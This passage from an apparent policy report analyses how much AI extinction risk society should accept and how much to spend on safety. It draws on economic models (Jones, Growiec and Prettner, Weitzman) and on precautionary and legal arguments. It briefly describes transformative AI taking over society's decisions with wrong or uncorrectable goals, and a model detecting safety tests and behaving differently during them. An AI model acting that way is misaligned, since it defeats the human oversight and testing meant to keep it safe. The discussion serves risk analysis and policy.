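The acceptable risk, p*, falls from 50% to 3.5% because the second function caps a year's welfare at 7, however rich people become, and it is already 6 today. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would deliver half of the remaining gain in 35 years without AI. AI therefore brings forward a small gain at the risk of extinction, which would destroy everything people already have. Even an AI that delivered infinite consumption on its first day would raise p* only to 4.8%.

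### Jones's results, and why longer lives change them

A draft of *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) begins with a model in which society chooses how long to run the AI. Each year of use brings 10% growth and a 1% chance of extinction. Society should stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because ten is the ratio of the growth rate to the annual risk. With logarithmic utility, consumption has to rise 55-fold before life becomes that valuable. That takes 40 years, with a total extinction risk of about one in three. With risk aversion of 2, consumption has to rise by only 57%, so society stops after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, society should not run the AI at all, even with logarithmic utility.

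Jones later summarised the published results for the single gamble in slides for a talk, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). The highest acceptable risk is about 33% with logarithmic utility and 2% or less with risk aversion of 2 or 3. If AI also halves mortality, it is about 25%, even with risk aversion of 3. The 2023 draft gives a fuller set of figures, which differ slightly from the published ones:

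| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

For anyone with risk aversion of 2 or 3, halving mortality matters more than infinite wealth, because wealth can raise a year's welfare only up to a ceiling, while lower mortality adds years. Jones assumes that 1% of people die each year and adds this to a 1% discount rate, so future welfare is discounted by 2% a year. At the ceiling of 7, total welfare would be 7/0.02, or 350. If mortality falls to 0.5%, the total becomes 7/0.015, or 467, which is a third higher. Extra consumption alone could not raise the total above 350. As Jones writes in the slides, "We do not need a 4th flat screen TV." From a person's own point of view, a death from cancer and a death from AI are equally bad,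 so a large enough cut in cancer deaths can make up for some risk of death from AI.

This is the best argument for accepting a substantial risk, and it is similar to the argument in India and much of Africa that delay leads to deaths. But it holds only if the dangerous AI is the sole source of the medical gains and society must take them now or never. If today's safer systems could deliver half of the gains, or if a few years of research would make the AI less dangerous, the acceptable risk would be lower. Jones concedes that it may be best to delay until the risk has fallen. He also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, and notes that many people consider extinction worse.

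### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in the paper behind the slides, assumes that AI development will go ahead and asks how much the United States should pay to make it safer. He starts with the coronavirus pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3% and Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP, mostly by limiting their economic activity. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large, so a similar effort could be worthwhile. Jones admits that nobody has shown 4% was the right amount for the pandemic, and the comparison mainly shows that a rich country will bear large costs to avoid deaths.

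His main argument uses the federal value of a statistical life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person ($85,000). Spread over two decades, that is roughly 5% of GDP a year. But this is the value of removing the whole risk, and spending might remove only part of it.

Jones therefore adds a formula for how spending reduces the risk. In the baseline case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in ten years' time, and safety work can remove at most half of that risk. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable risk. Each additional dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before. The best policy in this case is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

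Because these inputs are uncertain, Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges:

| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Risk of extinction without safety spending | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that spending can remove | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove | 0–99% |
| Value of a life | $5 million–$15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives | 5–20 |

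The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year across the runs. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of them and zero in 33%. It falls to zero when the risk is small, when little of the risk can be removed, or when money does little to reduce it. Starting from the baseline, either lowering the risk from 1% to 0.1% or making spending a fifth as effective is enough to bring the best level to zero.

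However, the baseline result is hard to reconcile with the model's inputs. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 a person. Cutting the risk of death by 0.33 percentage points is worth $33,000 a person if a life is valued at $10 million. The discrepancy seems to arise because the model compares the value of the lives saved by ten years of spending with the cost of only one year.

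A simpler but stricter test is whether the spending breaks even. Spending 1% of GDP a year for ten years costs $8,500 a person, so it must cut the risk by 0.085 percentage points to break even. On Jones's baseline assumptions, it would cut the risk by only about 0.034 points. Even the first dollar would return only about 40 cents, so the best amount to spend would be zero. If the initial risk were 5%, the median estimate in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the same programme would cut it by about 0.17 points, twice the reduction needed to break even. Spending 1% of GDP is therefore defensible for people who think the risk is well above 1%, or who expect safety spending to work better than Jones assumes, but it isn't justified in most scenarios.

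### What governments actually spend

One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school. Jones told Gilson that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". In a May 2026 talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, he said that $100 billion, or a third of 1% of GDP, is easy to justify.

Government budgets for AI safety are tiny by comparison. The British government gave an initial £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, which is about 0.004% of one year's GDP. In 2024 the US Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. A forum post by Impatient_Longtermist (2025), *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, puts global spending on AI safety from all funders at just over $100 million in 2024, but gives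 no source. The estimate may be much too low, since companies do safety work that outsiders cannot easily count. But even ten times as much would be only about 0.003% of American GDP.

A government can justify a larger budget with a simple break-even test instead of Jones's model. With 340 million American lives at stake, an extra $1 billion for safety research breaks even if it lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 3.4 million, and $100 billion breaks even if it lowers the risk by 1 in 34,000. Both reductions are much easier to believe than the one needed to justify spending 1% of GDP every year for a decade.

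Budgets also measure only part of what a country gives up for safety. The 4% of GDP in Jones's pandemic example was mostly lost activity rather than public spending. Similarly, if a rule delayed new models and cost the economy $310 billion in a year, that loss of 1% of GDP would not appear in any agency's budget. A government with a small safety institute could therefore be doing more for safety than one with a large institute, if it has strict rules and the other has none.

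### Growiec and Prettner's stricter limits

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, economists in Warsaw and Vienna, reach much more cautious conclusions than Jones. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026), which first appeared in 2025, concerns transformative AI, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. Such AI can lead to human extinction or permanent disempowerment in two ways. It may take over society's main decisions while pursuing the wrong goals, or it may take over with good goals that later go wrong and that nobody can correct. If each of the four uncertain steps (arrival, takeover, wrong goals, and goals that cannot be corrected) has a 50% chance, the probability of doom is about 19%.

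In the main case, a successful takeover raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, the discount rate is 3% and risk aversion is 1.5. A planner who wants the best for humanity should then accept transformative AI only on these terms:

| Danger | Acceptable only if |
|---|---|
| Certain extinction at a later date | It comes at least 196 years after the takeover |
| A single risk of extinction at the takeover | The risk is below 0.28% |
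| A 0.003% risk at the takeover, and goals that may prove fatal 50 years later | The chance of such goals is below 1.2% |
| A yearly risk that keeps rising as consumption grows | Never |

Removing the ceiling on welfare overturns this result. With logarithmic utility, the limit on a single risk rises from 0.28% to 45%. With risk aversion of 0.7, the planner should develop the AI at any risk short of certain extinction. Growiec and Prettner prefer a value above 1 because most estimates based on individual behavior are in that range. They warn that the decision may fall to a few political leaders and company heads who are much less risk-averse than the average person.

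The 0.28% limit also depends on Growiec and Prettner's less visible choice to set welfare at zero when people have only just enough to survive. Their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that minimum, which makes a year of life worth roughly 430 years' consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. With Jones's value and everything else unchanged, the limit rises to about 16%, so the claim that AI must be almost completely safe is much weaker than it looks.

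Their case for paying to reduce the risk holds up better. Even with logarithmic utility, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of extinction at the takeover. Using Jones's value of life lowers this only to about 80%. The sacrifice is less extreme than it sounds if consumption grows by 30% a year, because losing 87.5% of it then leaves people about seven years behind where they would have been. If growth is much slower, the same sacrifice sets them back much further, and they should be willing to pay less.

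Growiec and Prettner go too far when they apply this to sceptics. They argue that even Yann LeCun's very low risk estimate would justify giving up at least 10% of consumption each year. But that figure assumes a takeover happens, with a 1% chance of extinction at the time and a further 1% chance later. In their own illustration of LeCun's view, the chance of a takeover is only 0.5%, which reduces the total risk of extinction to 0.01%. Someone who thinks a takeover is that unlikely would give up far less consumption to prepare for it.

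### Who the planner is

All these calculations assume that a single planner decides for everyone, but people would set different limits. SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an article on Jones's work, notes that AI entrepreneurs may tolerate more risk than the average person. People in poorer countries might also accept more, because extra income is worth more to them. In the earlier illustration, with risk aversion of 2, a person with average American consumption accepts a risk of up to 3.5%, while someone with a fifth of that consumption accepts up to 18.5%. Both would face the same risk of extinction, so no single limit could satisfy them. The poorer person's gain also depends on receiving a fair share of the growth, which readers discussing the 2023 draft in *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth* thought unlikely.

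Competition leads to more risk than a planner would choose because, as Kolt points out, companies do not pay for most of the harm they might cause. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two rivals racing to build AI as capable as people, and finds that a planner would wait longer than either because the planner counts the damage to both. The rival that worries most about catastrophe, and trusts the other's safeguards least, has the strongest incentive to race. Jones describes the same problem to Gilson as a prisoner's dilemma. Each lab reasons that slowing down alone would change nothing and that it may be safer than its competitors. He suggests taxing AI chips to fund safety research.

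The calculations are still useful to governments despite this objection. A planner's limit is a standard for judging what companies do, much as a pollution limit is, and the gap between that limit and what companies do is a reason for regulation. But the objection does mean that no single government can carry out the planner's decision, because companies elsewhere could still release the AI.

### Future generations

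Jones's spending model counts only people alive today. If he adds future people equal in number to the present population, the best level of spending in the baseline rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. The model's problem with units affects both figures, but the direction of the change is right, because extinction is a greater loss when it also prevents later lives.

Future generations have a less predictable effect on the choice of whether to adopt AI. When Jones lowers the discount rate in the 2023 draft, with risk aversion of 2 and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too. Few people would accept a 91% risk. The figure results from adding up everyone's welfare, which makes a future better in proportion to the number of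 people alive at any time.

Other ways of valuing population give very different answers. The blogger harsimony's *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (2024) assumes AI doubles the rate of population growth and finds an acceptable risk of 52%. That risk falls to 8% if each additional person, like each additional dollar, adds less value than the last. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) points out that the discount rate should include the chance of extinction, because people may not be there to enjoy later benefits. The more likely people think extinction is, the less weight they give to the distant future, and the less reason they have to protect it.

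### Made-up inputs and uncertain effects

Jones calls the annual risks of 1% and 2% in the 2023 draft "completely made up", but the calculation still gives results that few people would have guessed. Infinite wealth justifies hardly more risk than 10% growth does, and halving mortality matters far more. One reader in the online discussion of the draft therefore went too far in arguing that numbers add nothing to the argument when so many of them are unknown or matters of opinion. The objection does apply to the simulations, though. A result that holds in 65% of the runs doesn't have a 65% chance of being true, because the share depends on the ranges Jones chose.

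The value of the bad outcome is also an assumption. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticises Jones for assuming that a superintelligence with the wrong goals will harm people, without considering what incentives it would have to help or harm them. If the bad outcome in the earlier illustration left people with half the welfare they would have had without AI, the acceptable risk would rise from 3.5% to 6.8%. If the bad outcome were worse than extinction, and as bad as success is good, the acceptable risk would fall to about 1.8%.

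There is even less evidence on what safety spending achieves. Jones's baseline implies that $1 billion removes about 1/45,000 of the removable risk. That seems low for the first billion, since only about 400 people worldwide worked on AI alignment in 2022, by an estimate that Growiec and Prettner cite. But some spending could achieve nothing, or could help companies build more powerful models sooner. A commenter on the post about underfunding points out that the best global health charities save a life for about $5,000, which is 1/2,000 of the $10 million per life that Jones uses. A safety programme can therefore pass a cost-benefit test and still do less good than another use of the money.

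Officials can calculate p* without estimating the probability of catastrophe, but they need an estimate to compare with it before they can act. With risk aversion of 2 and no medical gains, the illustration puts this limit at 3.5%. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives a 1% chance of a catastrophe by 2030 under rapid progress, and Christiano gives about a 10% chance of an AI takeover within a year. Officials would adopt the AI if they took 1% as the risk of extinction and refuse it if they took 10%.

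## When probabilities are unknown or losses have no clear limit

When a danger is unprecedented, officials may have no reliable estimate of its probability, not even two competing figures such as a 1% and a 10% risk of extinction. They may also have no agreed limit on how bad the outcome could be. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman showed that cost-benefit analysis can break down under these conditions. He wrote about climate change, but his argument applies to other unprecedented disasters.

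### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asks how much people should give up now to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in the distant future. An extra unit is worth little to a rich society and a great deal to a starving one, so the answer depends on how likely a collapse is. The argument, which economists call the dismal theorem, has four steps:

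1. Suppose growth in consumption follows a bell curve, and economists know how wide the curve is. Collapses become rarer faster than they become worse, so the answer is finite.
2. In practice, economists have to estimate the width from past data. Extreme events are rare, so the data contain few of them, and a much wider curve remains possible.
3. Economists who admit this must average over all the possible curves. The wide ones supply most of the extreme outcomes, which gives the average a fat tail.
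4. In a fat tail, the probability of a collapse shrinks more slowly than the value of an extra unit grows. The total is infinite, so people should give up almost anything to reduce the risk.

Suppose economists think the standard deviation of a bell curve, the usual measure of its width, is either 1 or 3, with equal probability. A fall of at least 10 units then has a probability of about 1 in 4,700. If they had used the average width of 2, the probability would have been 1 in 3.5 million. A mixture of two bell curves still technically has a thin tail, but Weitzman sets no upper limit on the width, which makes the tail fat.

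Let *y* be the growth in consumption, negative for a fall, and let η be the coefficient of risk aversion. As *y* becomes more negative, the value of an extra unit of consumption grows like e^(−ηy), but the probability of *y* shrinks only like 1/|y|^(n+k), where *n* is the number of past observations and *k* reflects prior knowledge. An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the expected value of an extra unit is infinite for any finite amount of data and any risk aversion above zero.

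Taken literally, this means spending nearly all of a country's income on prevention. To avoid this, Weitzman puts a very large but finite value on the survival of civilisation, much as governments put a value on a statistical life. The recommended policy then depends heavily on that value and on how far into the tail analysts look. Weitzman also concludes that the vaguer the probability of an extreme event, "the less ignorable" it is. British officials come close to doing the opposite when they find it hard to include a risk in the national register because they have too little evidence about it.

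### Replies from Nordhaus and Pindyck

William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for work on the economics of climate change, argued in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) identifies two: the harm from losing consumption must grow without limit as consumption approaches zero, and the tail must be very fat, not just fat.

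The first condition leads to absurd results. Suppose a country could deflect an asteroid for $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, the country should pay even if the chance of an impact is 1 in 10 followed by a million zeros. Nobody behaves this way, and Nordhaus suggests treating near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely undesirable.

To test the second condition, Nordhaus collected output figures for 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and looked at their worst decades. In a simplified version of the theorem, the infinite result requires risk aversion greater than one plus a number that measures how thin the tail is. That number was 4.2 for all the disasters, so risk aversion would have to exceed 5.2, far above the usual estimates. For declines of more than 70%, the number was about 2.4, which lowers the requirement to about 3.4. Some economists use values that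 high. Every country in the sample survived, and most could still trade with neighbours that were doing better. Neither would be true after a global catastrophe, so more data of the same kind would not fix this limitation.

Nordhaus also points out that the theorem does not include policies. If nothing a government does can prevent the worst outcomes, those outcomes should not affect its choice, however bad they are. This supports the earlier conclusion that a poor country gains almost no safety by keeping AI-assisted diagnosis out of its clinics.

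Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, accepts that the tail may be fat but denies that the loss can be infinite. Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, compares two distributions of future warming. Both give about a 10% chance of more than 4.5°C, but the chance of more than 10°C is 0.7% with the thin tail and 4.1% with the fat one. Consumption falls as temperature rises, and 10°C of warming destroys 91% of it. Pindyck then assumes that beyond some temperature an extra unit of consumption stops becoming more valuable. With risk aversion of 2, Pindyck's formulas give these average values for an extra unit, which is worth 1 if there is no warming:

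| Value stops rising at | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10°C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 20°C | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| 100°C | 13.0 | 63 |
| No limit | 13.0 | Infinite |

If the limit is 5°C, the thin tail justifies more spending than the fat one. The policy choice therefore depends on both the shape of the tail and the size of the worst loss.

Extinction puts a limit on the loss from AI, at least for people alive today. If a life is worth $10 million, the deaths of eight billion people are a loss of $80,000 trillion. The expected loss is then no longer infinite, but it can still justify large spending, since removing even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would be worth $80 billion. As Pindyck says of climate change, governments don't need a fat tail to justify action against a near-existential threat that they can reduce and that isn't wildly improbable.

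Pindyck also objects that governments face other possible catastrophes, such as pandemics and nuclear terrorism. A government that would pay 10% of GDP to avoid any one of twelve such disasters cannot pay 120% to avoid them all. Spending on AI safety therefore has to compete with other precautions, as well as with growth.

Weitzman later retreated somewhat, saying he was far more committed to the "simple basic ideas" of the approach than to its technical details (Weitzman 2011). Neither reply refutes those ideas. When data on extreme outcomes are missing, leaving those outcomes out of an analysis is still an assumption, and it can determine the result.

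### Whether a fat tail of benefits cancels the argument

AI might also turn out far better than anyone expects, so the distribution could have a fat upper tail too. Whether this offsets the lower tail depends on risk aversion. In the earlier illustration with risk aversion of 2, a year's welfare is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today. A one-in-a-thousand chance that consumption rises a thousandfold adds only about 0.001 to expected welfare, because welfare is already 6 and cannot exceed 7. The same chance of a thousandfold fall subtracts about 1, a thousand times as much.

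In that comparison, near-starvation is hundreds of times worse than being dead. If extinction, with a welfare of zero, is the worst that can happen, the loss falls to 0.006. The bad tail still outweighs the good one, but by six to one instead of a thousand to one.

The result reverses if risk aversion is below 1. Welfare then has no ceiling, and a fat enough upper tail can make the expected benefit infinite. This is why Growiec and Prettner's planner, with risk aversion of 0.7, would accept any risk short of certain extinction. Counting the number of lives can also remove the ceiling, because a successful future might contain vastly more people than the present. But extinction would destroy that future too. A larger upside raises the value of both getting AI right and surviving long enough to do so. It therefore favours haste only if the opportunity would otherwise disappear.

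### When the argument itself may be wrong

Some people avoid these difficulties by calculating that the probability of catastrophe is negligible. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a calculation gives the probability only if the argument behind it is sound. The true risk has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if faulty) × P(faulty)

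Suppose a safety report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of containing a serious fault, and the risk is 1% if it does. The total is

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001

or about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the reported figure. Ord and colleagues use a milder assumption in their own example, a risk of 1 in 1,000 if the argument is faulty, and still arrive at about one in a million.

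A fault rate of 1 in 1,000 is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Physicists make mistakes too. In 1954 the designers of an American nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium.

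Their main test case is the particle collider. Before one opened at Brookhaven in New York, physicists estimated that the chance of it creating a form of matter that would consume the Earth was below two in a billion per year. The argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the whole argument had a 0.3% chance of being wrong, far more than the risk it estimated. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom later found that the physicists had wrongly treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, although nobody would be alive to observe the Earth's destruction. The corrected estimate was even lower, but by then the collider had run for five years on a faulty safety argument.

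This correction for model error matters most for estimates near 0% or 100%, and much less for those in between. Yann LeCun puts the risk of an AI catastrophe below 0.01%. If his reasoning has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the risk is 1% in that case, the total is about 0.11%, at least ten times his figure. The same assumptions lower an estimate of 10% only to 9.1%, but lower one of 99.9% to about 90%.

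More evidence can reduce the problem if it is independent. Physicists later gave three separate reasons why black holes from the Large Hadron Collider would be harmless, so all three would have to be wrong for the black holes to be dangerous. An AI developer can do something similar by showing that a model can't design a pathogen, and that its safeguards would stop a user who tried to make it design one. But if both claims rest on the same tests, both could be wrong if the model detects the tests and behaves differently during them.

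### How to combine experts who disagree

Suppose three experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1% and 20%. The median is 1% and the mean is about 7%. If the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, removing the risk is worth $100 billion using the median and about $700 billion using the mean. A government can therefore raise its estimate sevenfold by choosing the mean over the median. Some forecasters instead average the logarithms of the odds, which gives a probability of about 1.3%.

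The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for averaging probabilities when someone thinks one of the experts is right but cannot tell which. With three experts, each then has a one-in-three chance of being right, so the expected loss is the average of the three expected losses. Averaging log odds can also produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. In one of the essay's examples, three experts judge three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, and averaging log odds gives each outcome 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%.

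Readers of the essay replied that medians and averaged log odds have predicted events better than means on forecasting sites. One reader imagined a lottery ticket whose chance of winning is 1 in 100 million according to nine people and 1 in 10 according to a tenth person. The mean is about 1 in 100, which makes the ticket look like a bargain. In the AI example, one expert similarly accounts for 95% of the mean.

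An average also doesn't show how much each expert knows. Nordhaus makes a similar criticism of Weitzman's climate figures, which average the upper limits from 22 studies. In Nordhaus's example, one study has 10 observations and another has 10,000. Analysts should pool the data, because averaging the two upper limits gives a figure about 18 times too high.

Officials who want an expected value should still default to the mean, because it reflects the possibility that the most worried expert is right. The median would stay at 1% even if the highest estimate rose from 20% to 90%. Before relying on the mean, though, officials should find out why the most worried expert disagrees with the others. An estimate of 20% deserves more weight from someone who has tested a dangerous model than from someone who misunderstood the question, as the tenth person probably did in the lottery example.

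### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

Even with agreed probabilities, a government may reject expected value as its decision rule. The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed an alternative for people who give bad outcomes more weight than expected value does. It starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each successive improvement multiplied by *r*(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², improvements count for less and the worst outcome counts for more.

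Suppose an AI programme has a 99% chance of yielding +10 and a 1% chance of yielding −500, while doing nothing yields 0:

- Expected value: 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 500 = +4.9
- Risk-weighted value: −500 + 0.99² × 510 = −0.15

The programme passes under expected value but narrowly fails under Buchak's rule. For a rare disaster, squaring the probability of success roughly doubles the weight on failure, which lowers the highest acceptable chance of disaster in this example from 1.96% to 0.99%. This change is smaller than the sevenfold difference between the three experts' median and mean. A steeper function, such as r(p) = p¹⁰, would have a larger effect, giving a rare disaster about ten times the weight it has under expected value.

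Critics object that someone who follows this rule may turn down free information, or make a plan and then want to abandon it halfway through. Buchak considers a range of attitudes to risk reasonable and argues that people who choose for strangers should assume the most cautious of them. If so, ministers should be more cautious when deciding for the public than when deciding for themselves.

### Maximin and two versions of precaution

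Maximin goes further and ignores probabilities. Under this rule, a government chooses the option with the best worst case. It would reject the programme above because −500 is worse than 0, even if the chance of failure were one in a billion. Maximin also gives little help when every option could end in disaster. Releasing a powerful model might lead to a loss of control, but withholding it might leave a country defenceless against a pandemic that the model could have stopped.

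Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who works on climate ethics, defends maximin as a precautionary principle for a narrow class of cases. He borrows three conditions from John Rawls: decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the alternatives have unacceptable outcomes. He adds that the feared outcome must be realistic, which excludes invented dangers.

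AI meets some of these conditions better than others. Extinction is unacceptable, and incidents in which models broke into other organisations' systems make a loss of control more realistic than it once seemed. Probability estimates exist but are unreliable. The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. It holds for a rich country that would mainly gain more consumption, which has little value in Jones's model, but not for a patient whose life depends on a new drug or a poor country where higher incomes would prevent deaths. Gardiner's principle is therefore a better argument against risking catastrophe for wealth than against risking it for medicine.

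Cass Sunstein, best known as a critic of precaution, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle is paralysing, because regulation and inaction both carry risks and the principle forbids both. But Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) stress in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the same book makes an exception for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. Under Sunstein's "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", regulators would adopt a large margin of safety against these risks and choose the least costly way of achieving it.

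Sunstein's version is easier to use than maximin because it lets officials consider what a precaution costs and what new dangers it creates. Its weakness is that officials could disagree about whether the exception applies to AI. A sceptical official could say it doesn't, because forecasters do assign probabilities to AI catastrophe. But their estimates range from under 0.01% to 99.9%, and a worried official could reply that this is no better than having no estimates.

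### The case against chasing tiny probabilities

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less probable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He cites the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Price also argues that when missing a danger would do far more harm than a false alarm, the people who want to dismiss the danger should carry the heavier burden of proof.

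Taken to an extreme, this reasoning makes people easy to exploit. In a thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, an unarmed mugger asks for a wallet and promises to return the next day with a fantastic reward. The victim thinks the mugger is very unlikely to keep the promise. But the mugger can keep raising the promised reward until its expected value exceeds the value of the wallet, and someone who maximises expected value will then hand over the wallet.

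Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that this problem is hard to escape. In their example, a dying person has a ticket that guarantees one more year of good life. Someone offers to swap it for a ticket that pays ten times as many years but has a chance of paying out that is 0.1% lower than the current ticket's, then offers another swap on the same terms, and so on. Each swap looks like an excellent deal. After 10,000 swaps, the person has a 1-in-22,000 chance of an unimaginably long life and will otherwise die immediately. Further swaps would keep shrinking that chance toward zero.

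Beckstead and Thomas find only three ways to respond, all uncomfortable. The person can be reckless and accept every swap, be timid and at some point refuse an enormous gain to avoid a tiny extra risk, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. Expected value with no limit on how good life can be leads to recklessness, while a ceiling on welfare leads to timidity.

Some philosophers propose ignoring any probability below a threshold. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die on a given day. Bradley Monton has more recently suggested about 1 in 2 quadrillion. Published figures on AI are mostly far above both, although they cover different periods and outcomes:

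| Probability | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| About 10% | Christiano's estimate of an AI takeover within a year |
| 1% | Median expert, catastrophe by 2030 with rapid progress |
| 0.08% | Median expert, catastrophe by 2030 with slow progress |
| 0.01% | Buffon's threshold, and the upper limit of LeCun's estimate |
| 1 in 3.4 million | Cut in extinction risk that would justify $1 billion of US safety research |
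| 1 in 2 quadrillion | Monton's threshold |

Price answers Pascal's mugging in the same way, arguing that the claimed probabilities of AI disaster are "very far from tiny". This is right about the total risk, but a single precaution may change that risk by much less than 1 in 10,000, and a government that used Buffon's threshold would then ignore the precaution. A threshold makes more sense for a whole programme than for its parts, because it gives perverse results when officials apply it to one measure at a time. If 1,000 safety measures each cut the risk by 1 in 100,000, together they would cut it by one percentage point, yet the government would reject every one. It could also approve 1,000 models with a 1-in-100,000 risk each and end up with a total risk of about 1%.

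The objections become serious when the case for action depends on enormous numbers of future people. At a probability of one in a trillion, the extinction of eight billion people amounts to 0.008 expected deaths. Nobody would pay much to prevent that if they counted only people alive today, so a large sum could be justified only by counting people who may never exist. At a probability of 0.08%, the deaths of a tenth of humanity amount to 640,000 expected deaths, so the case for action doesn't depend on counting future people.

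Ord and colleagues discuss the related worry that dropping a pencil could end the world, since nobody can completely rule it out. They reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two possibilities cancel out. The possibilities don't cancel out for AI, because researchers can describe how a system might escape control and can test for some of the abilities it would need.

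### Whether international law requires precaution

Druzin and colleagues argue that governments already have a legal duty to act. They start from the 1992 Rio Declaration, in which governments agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The declaration is about the environment, but treaties and courts have since extended precaution to public health and some technologies. In 2011, judges at the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea linked precaution to a general duty of care that applies once there are "plausible indications of potential risks".

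Druzin and colleagues turn next to the right to life, which most countries have accepted by treaty. They argue that this right requires governments not only to avoid killing people but also to protect them from foreseeable threats, and that precaution extends this duty to threats that scientists have not yet proved. A practical reason for invoking the right is that it may be hard to find an international court that can hear a general complaint about precaution, whereas human rights courts already hear right-to-life complaints and have begun to receive climate cases.

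The first step is more doubtful. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel observed that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of law. In 2010 the International Court of Justice held, in a dispute over pulp mills, that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge both rulings and concede that requiring developers to prove their products safe does not yet have enough international support. There is much firmer support for a weaker reading, in which precaution permits governments to restrict AI but doesn't oblige them to. That reading would still help a government defend a safety rule against a complaint that it restricts trade.

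They also respond to a cost-benefit argument against regulation. The legal scholar John McGinnis contrasts the "certainty of substantial benefits" from AI with the lack of consensus that it threatens human existence. He would postpone rules on that threat until regulators know more. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin, of a technology think tank in Washington, warn that precaution based on exaggerated fears would slow innovation, growth and social progress.

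Druzin and colleagues reply that the Rio Declaration calls for cost-effective measures rather than a cost-benefit test, and that Sunstein, whose work such critics rely on, makes an exception for catastrophes. They could also have challenged McGinnis's contrast, because although the benefits of existing AI are certain, both the benefits and the dangers of the next frontier model are forecasts. A lack of consensus is also a reason to use a range of probabilities rather than zero.

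The distinction between the two tests creates a problem for their own argument, however. A cost-effectiveness test identifies the cheapest way to reach a given level of safety but does not determine what that level should be. If one rule cuts the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.5% for $2 billion and another cuts it to 0.1% for $200 billion, each may be the cheapest way to reach its level of risk. A government could adopt the first, reject the second and plausibly claim to have met its duty.

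## Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

A government that cannot agree on the odds of a disaster, or on how cautious to be, can wait until it knows more before choosing between releasing an AI system and banning it. Three economists worked out the value of waiting in 1974: Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*.

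When a developer wants to flood a valley for a dam, officials can preserve the valley this year and still flood it next year, but they cannot undo the flooding. If they expect to learn more about the valley's worth, preserving it also has option value, and an analyst who leaves this out will favour the dam too often. This is true even if the agency is risk-neutral, as the restored Circular A-4 assumes.

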